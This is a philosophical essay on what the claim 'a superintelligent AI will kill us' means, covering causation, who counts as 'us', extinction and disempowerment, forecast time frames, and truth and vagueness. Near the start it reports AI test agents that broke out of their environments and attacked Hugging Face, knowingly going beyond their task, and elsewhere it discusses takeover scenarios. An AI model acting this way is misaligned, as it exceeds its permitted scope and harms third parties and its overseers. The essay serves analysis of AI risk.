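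These cases also overlap. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests, which makes the break-in sound like an accident. But METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and attacked it anyway. The attack was an accident from OpenAI's perspective but deliberate on the agents' part, and a catastrophe that killed everyone could also be both.

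### Too many causes, or none

The but-for test often identifies several causes when we want one. The agents broke into Hugging Face, but they used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and they got out through flaws in a piece of software. OpenAI had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The attack might have failed if any one of these had been different, so we can't use the test to decide which of them to call *the* cause.

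Failures to act make this harder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Stopping it might have prevented the break-in, but a pause in early July, after agents had caused an outage, did not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI started after that pause. We can't apply the but-for test to the June 27 decision because nobody knows what OpenAI would have discovered if it had stopped the test.

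The test can also fail to identify any cause. If we had removed any one of the 700 agents, the others would probably have carried on. METR describes agents that independently came up with the same ideas, including two separate message boards within about five hours. Few of the agents would pass the but-for test individually, but together they obviously caused the attack. If an equally large group of copies killed everybody, someone who tested each copy separately might conclude that no AI had killed us.

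This problem also arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the but-for test, so courts have used other tests that count both as causes. Such tests also work for AIs, but using them means giving up "but for" as the definition of killing.

The test can also fail when there is a second AI. Suppose one company's AI kills everyone in June, and another company's AI would have done so in December. Without the first AI, we would still have been dead by the end of the year, so the test implies that the first AI didn't cause our deaths. We can avoid this result by asking only about the deaths in June. But if we describe events that narrowly, a power cut that delayed the killing from May to June also counts as a cause of the deaths in June.

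### Slow displacement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a possible catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control, though no AI attacks people or seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after human interests, and people lose influence over them. These losses reinforce each other because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy.

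Suppose this process ends in deaths because people with no income or political influence can no longer get food. They would have lived but for the spread of AI. Yet no single AI passes the test, because if we removed one system, a competitor's would do the same job. No single person or company involved passes it either, because a company that refused to automate would lose its customers to one that did.

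We might still say that AI killed these people, just as we say cars kill people. But "*a* superintelligent AI killed them" would be false or at best strained, because no particular system did it and perhaps none was superintelligent. Someone who fears slow displacement and someone who fears a hostile machine can both say "AI will kill us" while predicting very different events.

### What changes the probability

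Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die this century in a catastrophe that would not have happened without superintelligent AI. She divides that 10% into four outcomes that don't overlap: 4% for an AI acting on its own aims, 1% for an accident, 2% for a person using an AI as a weapon, and 3% for slow displacement. If she thinks only the first outcome would make the claim true, she gives the claim a 4% chance. Including accidents raises that to 5%, adding weapons raises it to 7%, and adding displacement raises it to 10%. Her probability for the claim rises only because she counts more outcomes as killing by an AI, while her expectations about the future stay the same.

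Whether she counts each copy or each set of weights as one AI usually won't change her figure, because the same people die in the same way. It matters if she is predicting what the *first* superintelligent AI will do, or if she thinks that only a group could be superintelligent but doesn't count a group as an AI.

Counting people and firms as part of "an AI" has a larger effect. If the owner of a company used its models to kill everybody, most of us would call that a person using a weapon. But if the company and its models together make up one AI, that AI has acted on its own aims, and part of the forecaster's 2% for weapons moves into the 4%. If she counts both accidents and deliberate acts, though, her total stays the same whether she calls a disaster like the one at Hugging Face an accident or a deliberate act.

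## Who "us" is and what counts as humanity dying or surviving

The claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us can be true or false of the same outcome, depending on who "us" is and what has to happen to us. For example, a hostile AI might kill eight billion people but miss a few thousand, or AI might slowly displace people and leave everyone alive but powerless.

### Three meanings of "us"

"Us" can mean the people now alive, the human species, or whoever carries on what humans value, such as science, art and morality. For now these are all the same group, because living humans are the only creatures we know of that do that, but later one group could die out while another survives.

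Everyone alive today will probably be dead in about 130 years, with or without AI. We don't call that extinction, because our descendants will have replaced us. A superintelligence could cause a similar replacement much faster by killing all of us and then raising a new generation from frozen embryos. The human species would continue, and if the children grew up with our books and music, much of what we value would continue too.

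If they grew up without them, the species would survive, but much else would be lost. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that an earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species survives in this case but a lot of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

A superintelligence that arrives in 300 years probably can't kill anyone now alive. Someone who says it will kill "us" means humanity, much as a Frenchwoman born in 1990 might say "we won in 1918" and mean France.

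The species could also end while something else carries on what we value. According to *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025), most people take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Many futurists instead count our successors as part of humanity, even if they are machines. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish soon without humanity going extinct. So two people can both oppose human extinction even though one wants to preserve our species and the other wants to replace it with a better one.

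Even if two speakers mean different things by "human extinction", both oppose a future in which everyone dies and nothing takes our place. "I oppose human extinction" therefore tells us something about what they want before they explain the term, and Torres goes too far in concluding that the sentence is meaningless until they do.

Torres has also given names to the different outcomes. An article in Salon (2023) mentions at least six types of human extinction and defines three of them:

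- **terminal extinction**: our species dies out forever;
- **final extinction**: our species dies out forever and leaves no successors;
- **normative extinction**: we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that matters.

If an AI killed everyone and then broke down, the extinction would be both terminal and final. If the AI instead built a civilisation of machines, the extinction would be terminal but not final. It would also be normative if the machines lacked something essential, but people disagree about what is essential. Someone who thinks successors must be conscious would call the extinction normative if the machines felt nothing.

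### Existential risk and extinction

Many people use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* calls this the colloquial sense and contrasts it with the much broader sense that most specialists use.

The specialist sense comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do drastic and lasting damage to its potential. Bostrom sorts these outcomes into four kinds. A "bang" is a relatively sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", a condition with abilities far beyond our present ones. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly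 everything we value.

Bostrom's 2013 version, which *Extinction of the human species* cites, refers to "premature" extinction and to the potential for "desirable" development. The word "premature" means that humanity could last for billions of years, do most of what it could have done, and then die out without this counting as an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one of his three main types, as the EA Forum's *Human extinction* notes. The other two are a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia that nobody can escape.

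On these definitions, an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody. In one of Bostrom's crunches, becoming posthuman turns out to be too technically difficult, but everyone could still live a long and pleasant life. A disaster can also kill most people without being existential. Truthdig cites a study in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia leaves three billion survivors. The war would have killed about five billion people, but if the survivors rebuilt civilisation, it would not have been an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives a probability for existential catastrophe has therefore not said how likely AI is to kill us.

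If a machine can count as life, Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers a superintelligence that killed every human. Such life would then have survived, and the disaster would be existential only if the machine wasted its potential. Bostrom evidently didn't mean this in 2002, because he lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device. Most of us would agree that such a machine doesn't carry on anything worth having, but then we call the outcome extinction partly because of what we value.

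### How many have to die

If an AI kills every human being, the claim is true on almost any reading of "us". If a few thousand people survive, its truth is less clear. A biologist would say the species still exists, because a species goes extinct only when its last member dies. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" would be false in that case.

Yet few people would be comforted. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. She thinks humanity is over in this case even though humans still exist. She also asks how many people are needed for humanity to continue, and compares this to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. She thinks the lack of a clear answer counts against defining humanity as all living humans. But under that definition, humanity ends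 when no humans are left, which is a fairly clear cutoff. The heap problem arises only if we require more than one survivor.

Some people care mainly about whether the survivors can recover. Truthdig reports that somebody on Twitter asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable reproductive population, "with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. He was discussing how many deaths would be acceptable, not what "die" means, but his answer shows that a person can see an enormous difference between a disaster that kills almost everyone and one that kills everyone.

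The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same distinction. As Torres explains, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much bigger, because only the death of everyone would rule out all future people. Torres traces the disagreement to two things that can be bad about extinction. *Going* extinct involves suffering and billions of early deaths, while *being* extinct means that nobody comes after us.

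The claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us is literally about deaths. If shelling kills 990 of the 1,000 soldiers in a regiment, a soldier who predicted "the guns will kill us" was right by ordinary standards. By the same standards, an AI that killed 99% of humanity would make the claim true, even without causing extinction. An AI could also cause extinction without killing anyone. If it sterilised everybody and looked after them until they died of old age, humanity would end, but "it killed us" would be false or at best a figure of speech.

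### Alive but powerless

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a two-step argument. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. To make "destroy" clearer, they distinguish four outcomes:

- **extinction**, in which human life ends completely;
- **near-extinction**, in which the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years;
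- **loss of autonomy**, in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny;
- **loss of control**, in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

Under one definition, humanity is destroyed if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct or loses its autonomy, but survives if it only loses control. So we would survive if AIs wrote the laws but let us choose our jobs and spouses, and be destroyed if they chose those for us too. Many cases would fall between these two, such as a world in which people may choose among three jobs that an AI has picked for them.

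The classification also depends on the period, which they set at a few thousand years. Suppose an AI kills 99% of humanity, leaving 80 million people. If the population then grows by 1% a year, it returns to eight billion in about 460 years. That recovery is too fast for the event to count as near-extinction in their sense, so humanity counts as surviving even though the AI killed almost eight billion people.

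Cappelen and colleagues write that their choice of terms doesn't substantively affect their arguments, though a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. Readers can substitute their own terms without changing the argument's structure, but the choice affects both of its steps. A broader notion of destruction makes it easier for AI to become "extremely powerful" and easier for it to destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" AI systems as ones with the abilities required to threaten humanity's survival. An AI that could dominate us without being able to kill us all therefore meets the definition if survival requires autonomy, but may not if survival requires only that some of us stay alive.

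Permanent powerlessness isn't death, though there is a serious reason to group the two. When Bostrom classifies the risks that individuals face, he calls an outcome "terminal" if it kills a person or permanently cripples her potential to live the sort of life she aspires to, and his examples include a life sentence in prison. But a judge who sentences someone to life in prison hasn't killed him. Someone who expects AI to rule over us forever should say so, rather than say that it will "kill us", because listeners will take that to mean that people will die.

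Finneron-Burns goes further than Cappelen and colleagues. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would end if a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, or if everybody lived a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. The virus case is persuasive, since creatures without language or science would have lost most of what sets humans apart. It is harder to accept that wretched lives would amount to extinction, because we need to be able to say that humanity is suffering, and on her definition humanity would no longer exist if it suffered badly enough.

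### Changed or replaced

An AI might change people instead of killing them. It could move their minds onto computers, freeze them for later revival, or alter their genes until they belonged to another species.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that changing into another species need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into. Torres argues that people who want our species to disappear in this way are "pro-extinctionist", even when they warn about extinction. The term correctly describes what would happen to *Homo sapiens* if the change were complete. But if the change were slow, there would be no obvious moment when the species died out. Every child could belong to the same species as its parents, even if the last generation could not have children with people like us.

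An AI that froze everyone might have killed us or saved us, depending on whether it ever revived us. A frozen woman has no heartbeat, so a doctor today would declare her dead. But if somebody revived her in 200 years, we would probably say that she had survived.

Peaceful replacement divides people most sharply. Suppose humans have fewer and fewer children until the last people die comfortably of old age, and conscious machines carry on science and art. Finneron-Burns notes that Ord wants his term "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs would be our descendants, because humans would have made them and they would have learned from human culture. Our biological descendants will also change, and in time their values may seem as alien to us as a machine's. Hanson therefore thinks we have less reason than we suppose to treat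 artificial descendants as invaders.

Hanson's argument is strongest when the replacement is peaceful, and it helps much less with a superintelligence that kills us. A son who murders his parents is still their descendant, but his parents are dead. Someone could agree with Hanson that humanity would continue in its machines and also believe that those machines will kill every living person.

Finneron-Burns rejects even peaceful replacement. She thinks humanity would end if machines took our place, even if they could do everything humans can. She acknowledges that people who hold this view have to explain why human bodies matter, and suggests an explanation that draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the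 universe, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. By contrast, according to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than we do, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

The table lists these outcomes. In the rows about Bostrom and Ord, an "existential catastrophe" need not involve anybody's death.

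| Outcome | Who counts it as death or destruction | Who counts it as survival |
|---|---|---|
| An AI kills every human | Nearly everyone | Only someone who accepts the AI as humanity's successor |
| A few thousand people are left and can't rebuild | Finneron-Burns; Cappelen and colleagues; an existential catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord | Anyone who means that the species still exists |
| Most people die, and the rest recover within centuries | Anyone who means the people now alive | Cappelen and colleagues; not an existential catastrophe for Bostrom or Ord |
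| Humans live on without meaningful choices, permanently | Cappelen and colleagues; an existential catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord | Anyone who takes "kill" literally |
| AIs rule, but people keep their personal freedom | Few people, though it may be an existential catastrophe | Cappelen and colleagues |
| An AI moves everyone's mind onto computers | Finneron-Burns; people who think that we are our bodies | Bostrom and Ord; people who think that we are our minds |
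| An AI freezes everyone for revival | Doctors, by today's standards | People who expect the revival to work |
| Humans change into another species | Anyone who means *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom, if the change is a good one |
| Machines peacefully replace humans | Finneron-Burns | Ord, if the machines are moral agents; Hanson |

### Whether an upload would be you

An *upload* is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer. Bostrom writes that a successful transfer would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If a superintelligence scanned everyone's brain, destroyed the bodies in the process, and ran the uploads in a pleasant simulated world, would it have killed us?

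If people are replaced by uploads that aren't conscious, humanity has died. Whether uploads are conscious seems to be a matter of fact, though nobody knows how to check. Even if they are, philosophers would disagree about whether the original people survived, because they have different theories of what makes someone the same person over time.

On psychological theories, which go back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, you survive as long as your memories and character continue in the right way. The upload remembers your childhood and has your sense of humour, so you have survived. On biological theories, you are a human animal, so you died when that animal died in the scanner, and the computer is running a very good copy of you.

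Both kinds of theory have trouble with other cases. Psychological theories imply that an upload who remembers your childhood is you, but if the scanner leaves your body unharmed, you are also still sitting in the chair, and one person can't be two. Defenders of these theories often reply that you continue as the upload only if nobody else has an equal claim to be you. But then you would wake up in the computer only if somebody destroyed your body, and it is strange that this should make the difference. Biological theories have trouble with brain transplants. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most of us would say that you had gone with it, though most of the animal stayed behind.

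Parfit held the more radical view that in some cases we could know everything about the bodies and minds involved, and there would be no further fact about whether the later person was you. He also thought this shouldn't trouble us much, because what matters is that someone continues your mental life. If he is right, an upload could be a borderline case of survival, just as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness.

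Whether humanity has survived depends partly on facts, partly on what we mean by "survive" and partly on what we value, and the balance varies with the outcome. How many humans are still breathing is a question of fact, and so is whether anyone will revive people who have been frozen.

Ord answers whether "humanity" covers conscious machines by stating how he will use the word, but writers on extinction don't choose these definitions arbitrarily. Finneron-Burns defends hers partly because it reflects what people value about humans. Her disagreement with Shiller is partly about value, because even if they agreed to use separate words for "the species" and "the species and its machine successors", they would still disagree about whether we should let machines replace us.

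Uploading is the hardest case to classify. A woman about to be uploaded wants to know whether she will wake up, and she doesn't seem to be asking about English usage or her values. On the psychological and biological theories, her question has an answer that she could be wrong about, but on Parfit's view she may already know all the relevant facts.

### Christiano's three probabilities

Real forecasts also vary with the outcomes they cover. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, discussed AI risk on a podcast. Futurism quoted him as giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans are dead, and also up to a 50% chance of doom. A listener could easily mistake these for two answers to the same question.

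Christiano published separate estimates the same year to clear up the confusion. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 | How he reached it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build, 7% for smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
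| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% for takeover, 9% for the other deaths, 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. Christiano explained that by "most humans" he meant more than half. He had treated the 9% as an extra chance of extinction when he added up the 46%, but later admitted that this was imprecise.

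If the claim means that an AI takeover will kill most people, Christiano gives it an 11% chance of happening in the first ten years. Including wars and other disasters that follow from AI raises the figure to 20%, though some of those deaths are hard to blame on an AI. If permanent disempowerment counts as death, the figure is at least 22%, and if "doom" covers every way of ruining the future, it is 46%. Reporting the 46% as the chance that AI will kill us all would be misleading, because by Christiano's numbers most people survive the first ten years in most of those futures.

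His figures also imply that roughly half of AI takeovers would leave most people alive, at least at first. He thought AI systems might care about humans a little, which could be enough to keep us alive but not enough to leave us in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, so they disagree with him about both how likely a takeover is and what would happen after one.

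Christiano called the numbers best guesses that changed from day to day. He might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The difference between his 20% and 22% means very little, but the difference between 11% and 46% is too large to dismiss as day-to-day variation.

A later estimate groups the outcomes differently. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) will kill or disempower everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The 2.6% is closest in meaning to Christiano's 22% for takeover, but far lower. We can't compare it with his 11% for deaths in a takeover, because it combines killing with disempowerment. The periods also differ, since the 8% is for "the near future", while Christiano's ten years begin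 whenever somebody builds powerful AI.

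## The missing time frame

The claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us has no time frame, so it would be true whether this happened next week or tens of thousands of years from now. Christiano, by contrast, gave his probabilities for the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI.

### Why nobody can refute an undated prediction

In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, the philosopher John MacFarlane treats "it will be the case that" in the usual way, as true if the thing is the case at some later moment. On this definition, the claim is true if a superintelligent AI kills us at any later time, and false only if that never happens. As long as people are alive, it could still happen, so nobody can ever show that the claim has failed. If an asteroid killed everyone first, the claim would be false, but no one would be alive to know it.

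The denial of the claim has the opposite problem. "No superintelligent AI will ever kill us" could turn out wrong on any day, but it can't be proved right, however many years we survive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes a Boeing engineer who said that a plane with room for ten people was the biggest there would ever be. People refuted him by building bigger planes, but no one could have proved him right.

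Armstrong and his co-authors count only falsifiable statements about future AI as predictions, because a prediction should change what we expect to see. By that standard the undated claim barely qualifies. They add in a footnote that this is only their focus, and that they don't argue that only checkable predictions have meaning. They are right to add this, because "You will die" has no date and nobody can prove it wrong while you are alive, yet it is true. A missing date limits what we can find out about the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on what happens.

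The time frame also depends on who "us" refers to. If it means humanity, the claim has no deadline, but if it means the people now alive, the claim has an implicit deadline of about 130 years, after which our descendants could declare it false.

Years that pass without the disaster can still count against an undated claim. Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident that a superintelligent AI will kill us. She thinks that if it happens at all, it will happen in the next 100 years, with each year equally likely. If 50 years pass without it, she can rule out half of the 50% she gave the claim. That leaves 25 points for the claim and 50 for its denial, so her credence should fall to a third. After 90 years without it, her credence should be about 9%. Someone who refuses to say when she expects the disaster never has to lower her credence in this way, and critics can fairly call her position unfalsifiable.

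### Three clocks

A forecaster can give the claim a time frame by counting from today, counting from when somebody builds the first superintelligent AI, or naming a year. The table shows how predictions of each kind, all made in 2026, would turn out in three imaginary histories.

| What happens | "Within 40 years from now" | "Within ten years of the first one" | "Before 2100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in 2030, kills us in 2045 | True | False | True |
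| Built in 2060, kills us in 2068 | False | True | True |
| Built in 2095, kills us in 2101 | False | True | False |

A deadline counted from the day of the prediction moves later each time somebody repeats the prediction. Someone who says "within 20 years" in 2026 and again in 2036 has made two predictions, with deadlines in 2046 and 2056. Listeners who don't write down the dates will get the impression that the disaster is always 20 years away.

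Measuring the time frame from when somebody builds the first superintelligent system suits conditional versions of the claim, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's. Armstrong and colleagues accept conditional statements as predictions, though narrower ones. But if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, the time frame never begins. The start date is also unclear, because people who define superintelligence differently could place it years apart.

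Forecasting questions usually name a fixed year so that everybody knows when the time is up. But the period gets shorter as that year approaches. "Before 2100" covered a century in 2000 and covers about 74 years in 2026. A forecaster who keeps giving the same probability for "before 2100" as the years pass has therefore become more pessimistic about each remaining year, perhaps without noticing.

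### How the period changes the probability

Suppose the risk that a superintelligent AI kills us is the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance that the AI kills us at some point in those years is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

With an invented risk of 0.1% per year, the formula gives these figures:

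| Period | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% |
| 100 years | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 63% |
| 10,000 years | over 99.99% |

Two people who both believe the annual risk is 0.1% can seem to disagree badly if one is thinking of the next decade and the other of the next thousand years, because the first will say 1% and the second 63%. Two forecasters who both say 10% can also seem to agree when they don't. If one means the next decade and the other means the next century, the first believes in an annual risk about ten times as high.

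The probability also depends on which years the claim covers. Suppose a forecaster expects the first superintelligence in 2066, with no risk before then and a 0.1% risk each year afterwards. Her figure for the first century after it is built is 9.5%. For the century from 2026 it is 5.8%, because only 60 of those years carry any risk, and for the years before 2100 it is 3.3%. These three figures are consistent because they cover different periods.

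If the annual risk stays the same forever and nothing else kills us first, the undated claim is practically certain to come true, however small the risk is. But the risk might fade as we learn to control these machines. If it were 10% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total risk would never exceed about 19%. Two people can therefore agree about the next hundred years and still disagree about the undated claim, because one expects the danger to pass and the other doesn't.

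### The 2016 survey

In 2016 a public argument about superintelligence depended on the difference between "not soon" and "not dangerous". Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know what experts thought of Bostrom's warnings. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf, and he published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. The fellows were given Bostrom's strict 1998 definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Inverse reports that 80 replied.

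| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline made the stronger claim that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

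In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was worried. They compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also noted that Bostrom's book explicitly doesn't depend on a breakthrough being close. Bostrom had also surveyed leading AI researchers, and he had asked about harm. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity.

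Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could show. It combined people who thought superintelligence would never come with those who thought it would come later. These groups should give very different answers about the claim, since superintelligence might kill us if it comes in 2060 but will not if it never comes. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same data would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. "More than 25 years" is also a very wide answer. It covers the respondent quoted by BioEdge who expected superintelligence to take centuries, "But not never," as well as anyone who expected it in 26 years.

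Etzioni did have evidence against anyone who thought superintelligence was about to arrive, and its being far off can be a good reason to work on other problems first. In his response, he apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom but maintained that people should assess the risk from data. He left the remaining disagreements to be resolved with time.

By 2026 the typical expert date for artificial general intelligence was closer, though still decades off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050, provided that it arrives before 2100. In 2016 that date would have counted as "more than 25 years" away, but by 2026 it no longer did.

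### Whether a prediction can be true before the event

Adding a date doesn't remove every difficulty. Suppose somebody predicts that at noon on 21 December 2060 a particular machine will release a particular gas, and that every member of *Homo sapiens* will be dead within the hour. This prediction isn't seriously vague. But if the future is open, so that the machine might or might not release the gas, it is hard to see how the prediction could be true or false today.

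The puzzle goes back to Aristotle's *On Interpretation*, which discusses whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If it is already true that there will be one, it seems that the battle must happen, and if it is already false, it seems that the battle can't happen. Either way, deliberating would be pointless. Aristotle found this unacceptable, since what we decide affects what happens. On one common interpretation, he concluded that there must either be a battle or not, but that neither prediction is true or false yet. He allowed that one of them could be more likely. He also applied the argument to a prediction made ten thousand years ahead, because the length of time makes no difference to it.

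Someone could use the same reasoning to argue that if a superintelligent AI will kill us, trying to stop it is useless. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham had an answer to such arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* explains. He held that a statement made in the past can be true because of what happens later, and that such a truth is not yet beyond anyone's control. If the claim about AI is true, it may be true because people will fail to take precautions they could have taken, and its truth doesn't make them fail.

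In the 1920s the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave up the idea that every statement is true or false. His example, quoted in the Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic*, was the statement that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. He reasoned that if it were already true, he would have to be there, and if it were already false, he couldn't be, so he gave it a third value, halfway between true and false, which he called "the possible".

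The third value gives the wrong result for some combined statements. "He will be in Warsaw" and "he will not be in Warsaw" both get the third value, and by Łukasiewicz's rules so does "he will be in Warsaw or he will not". But that last statement is obviously true, whatever he decides to do. MacFarlane explains that adding more values doesn't help as long as the value of an "or" statement depends only on the values of its parts. The parts of "there will be a sea battle or there will not be an eclipse" may have the same values as the parts of "there will be a sea battle or there will not be a sea battle", but only the second statement is certain.

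Richmond Thomason avoided this problem in 1970 with a theory on which a prediction is true now if it comes true in every possible future, false now if it comes true in none, and neither true nor false otherwise. Every possible future has either a battle or no battle, so that statement is true. But the theory also allows an "or" statement to be true when neither half of it is true.

Under Thomason's rule, a prediction without a date can have a truth-value that it would lack with one. "You will die" is true now because it comes true in every possible future, while "you will die on 3 March 2051" is neither true nor false. Likewise, the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us would be true now if it eventually came true in every possible future, even if no particular date was settled.

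It can be hard to tell whether the claim comes true in every possible future, even when the probabilities are clear. The encyclopedia entry discusses Hirokazu Nishimura's example of the last day of life on Earth. It seems consistent to believe that a last day must come and also that, on any given day, life could go on for one more. But stringing together all those extra days gives a future in which life never ends, and logicians disagree about whether that future is really possible. The same question arises for humanity under a constant annual risk. The chance of escaping forever is zero, but if an endless run of lucky years is still a possible future, Thomason's rule doesn't make the undated claim true.

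Most people would probably say that the prediction for 2060 is already true or already false, and that we have to wait to find out which. Some philosophers defend this view by supposing that one of the possible futures is the one that will actually happen. MacFarlane objects that the other futures are then possible only in the sense that we can't rule them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that nobody has shown the view to be inconsistent, and it does fit the way we talk.

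MacFarlane wants to keep what is attractive in both positions. In his example, Jake says that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Both outcomes are still possible, so it seems wrong to call his statement true or false. The next day, during the battle, Sally tells him that he was right. MacFarlane thinks that both judgements are correct, because truth depends on when we assess a statement as well as on when somebody makes it. Jake's statement is neither true nor false as assessed on the first day, but true as assessed during the battle.

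The philosopher Gareth Evans had objected to this kind of view on the grounds that speakers wouldn't know what to aim at if a statement could be correct at one time and not at another. MacFarlane compares assertion to a game of rock, paper, scissors with several players, in which one move can beat one opponent and lose to another. In his account, a person who asserts something must defend it whenever somebody challenges it, and withdraw it if she can't. Jake might have to withdraw his prediction on the first day if somebody proved that it was not yet settled whether the battle would happen. A day later he could answer the same challenge by pointing at the ships.

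This means that the prediction about 2060 is neither true nor false now if both outcomes are open, but will be true or false as assessed from that afternoon. MacFarlane treats the time of assessment simply as a moment, so on his theory the prediction can apparently be true as assessed from then even if nobody is left alive to assess it.

All of these theories apply equally to elections, tomorrow's weather and Łukasiewicz's trip to Warsaw. A sceptic who says that the claim about superintelligent AI can't be true yet because the future is open has to say the same about any other uncertain forecast, however exact. Some philosophers think that vague statements can also lack a truth value, but the passage of time doesn't give them one. By the afternoon of 21 December everyone could know whether Łukasiewicz had been in Warsaw at noon, but waiting would not settle whether a man with borderline hair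 loss was bald.

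## Whether a vague prediction can be true or false

If a superintelligent AI forced everyone to upload their minds in 2060, the uploads could know exactly what it had done and still disagree about whether it had killed anybody. Richard Ngo, discussing his essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, imagines a friend who predicts human extinction without having thought about uploading, and concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether the prediction covers uploading.

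The sceptical argument has to establish the stronger conclusion that the claim about superintelligent AI has no truth-value however things turn out. Whether it does depends on what vagueness is, and philosophers have several theories of that. Even if predictions about an open future aren't true or false yet, we can ask what truth-value, if any, the claim would have under each theory once everything had happened.

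### A boundary nobody can find

According to *epistemicism*, every vague term has a sharp boundary, and a borderline case is one where we can't find out which side it falls on. In the theory's best-known defence, the 1994 book *Vagueness*, Timothy Williamson argues that if we take a heap apart one grain at a time, it stops being a heap at an exact moment, though we can never know when. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, argues that a vague sentence is likewise either true or false even in a borderline case, but nobody can find out which.

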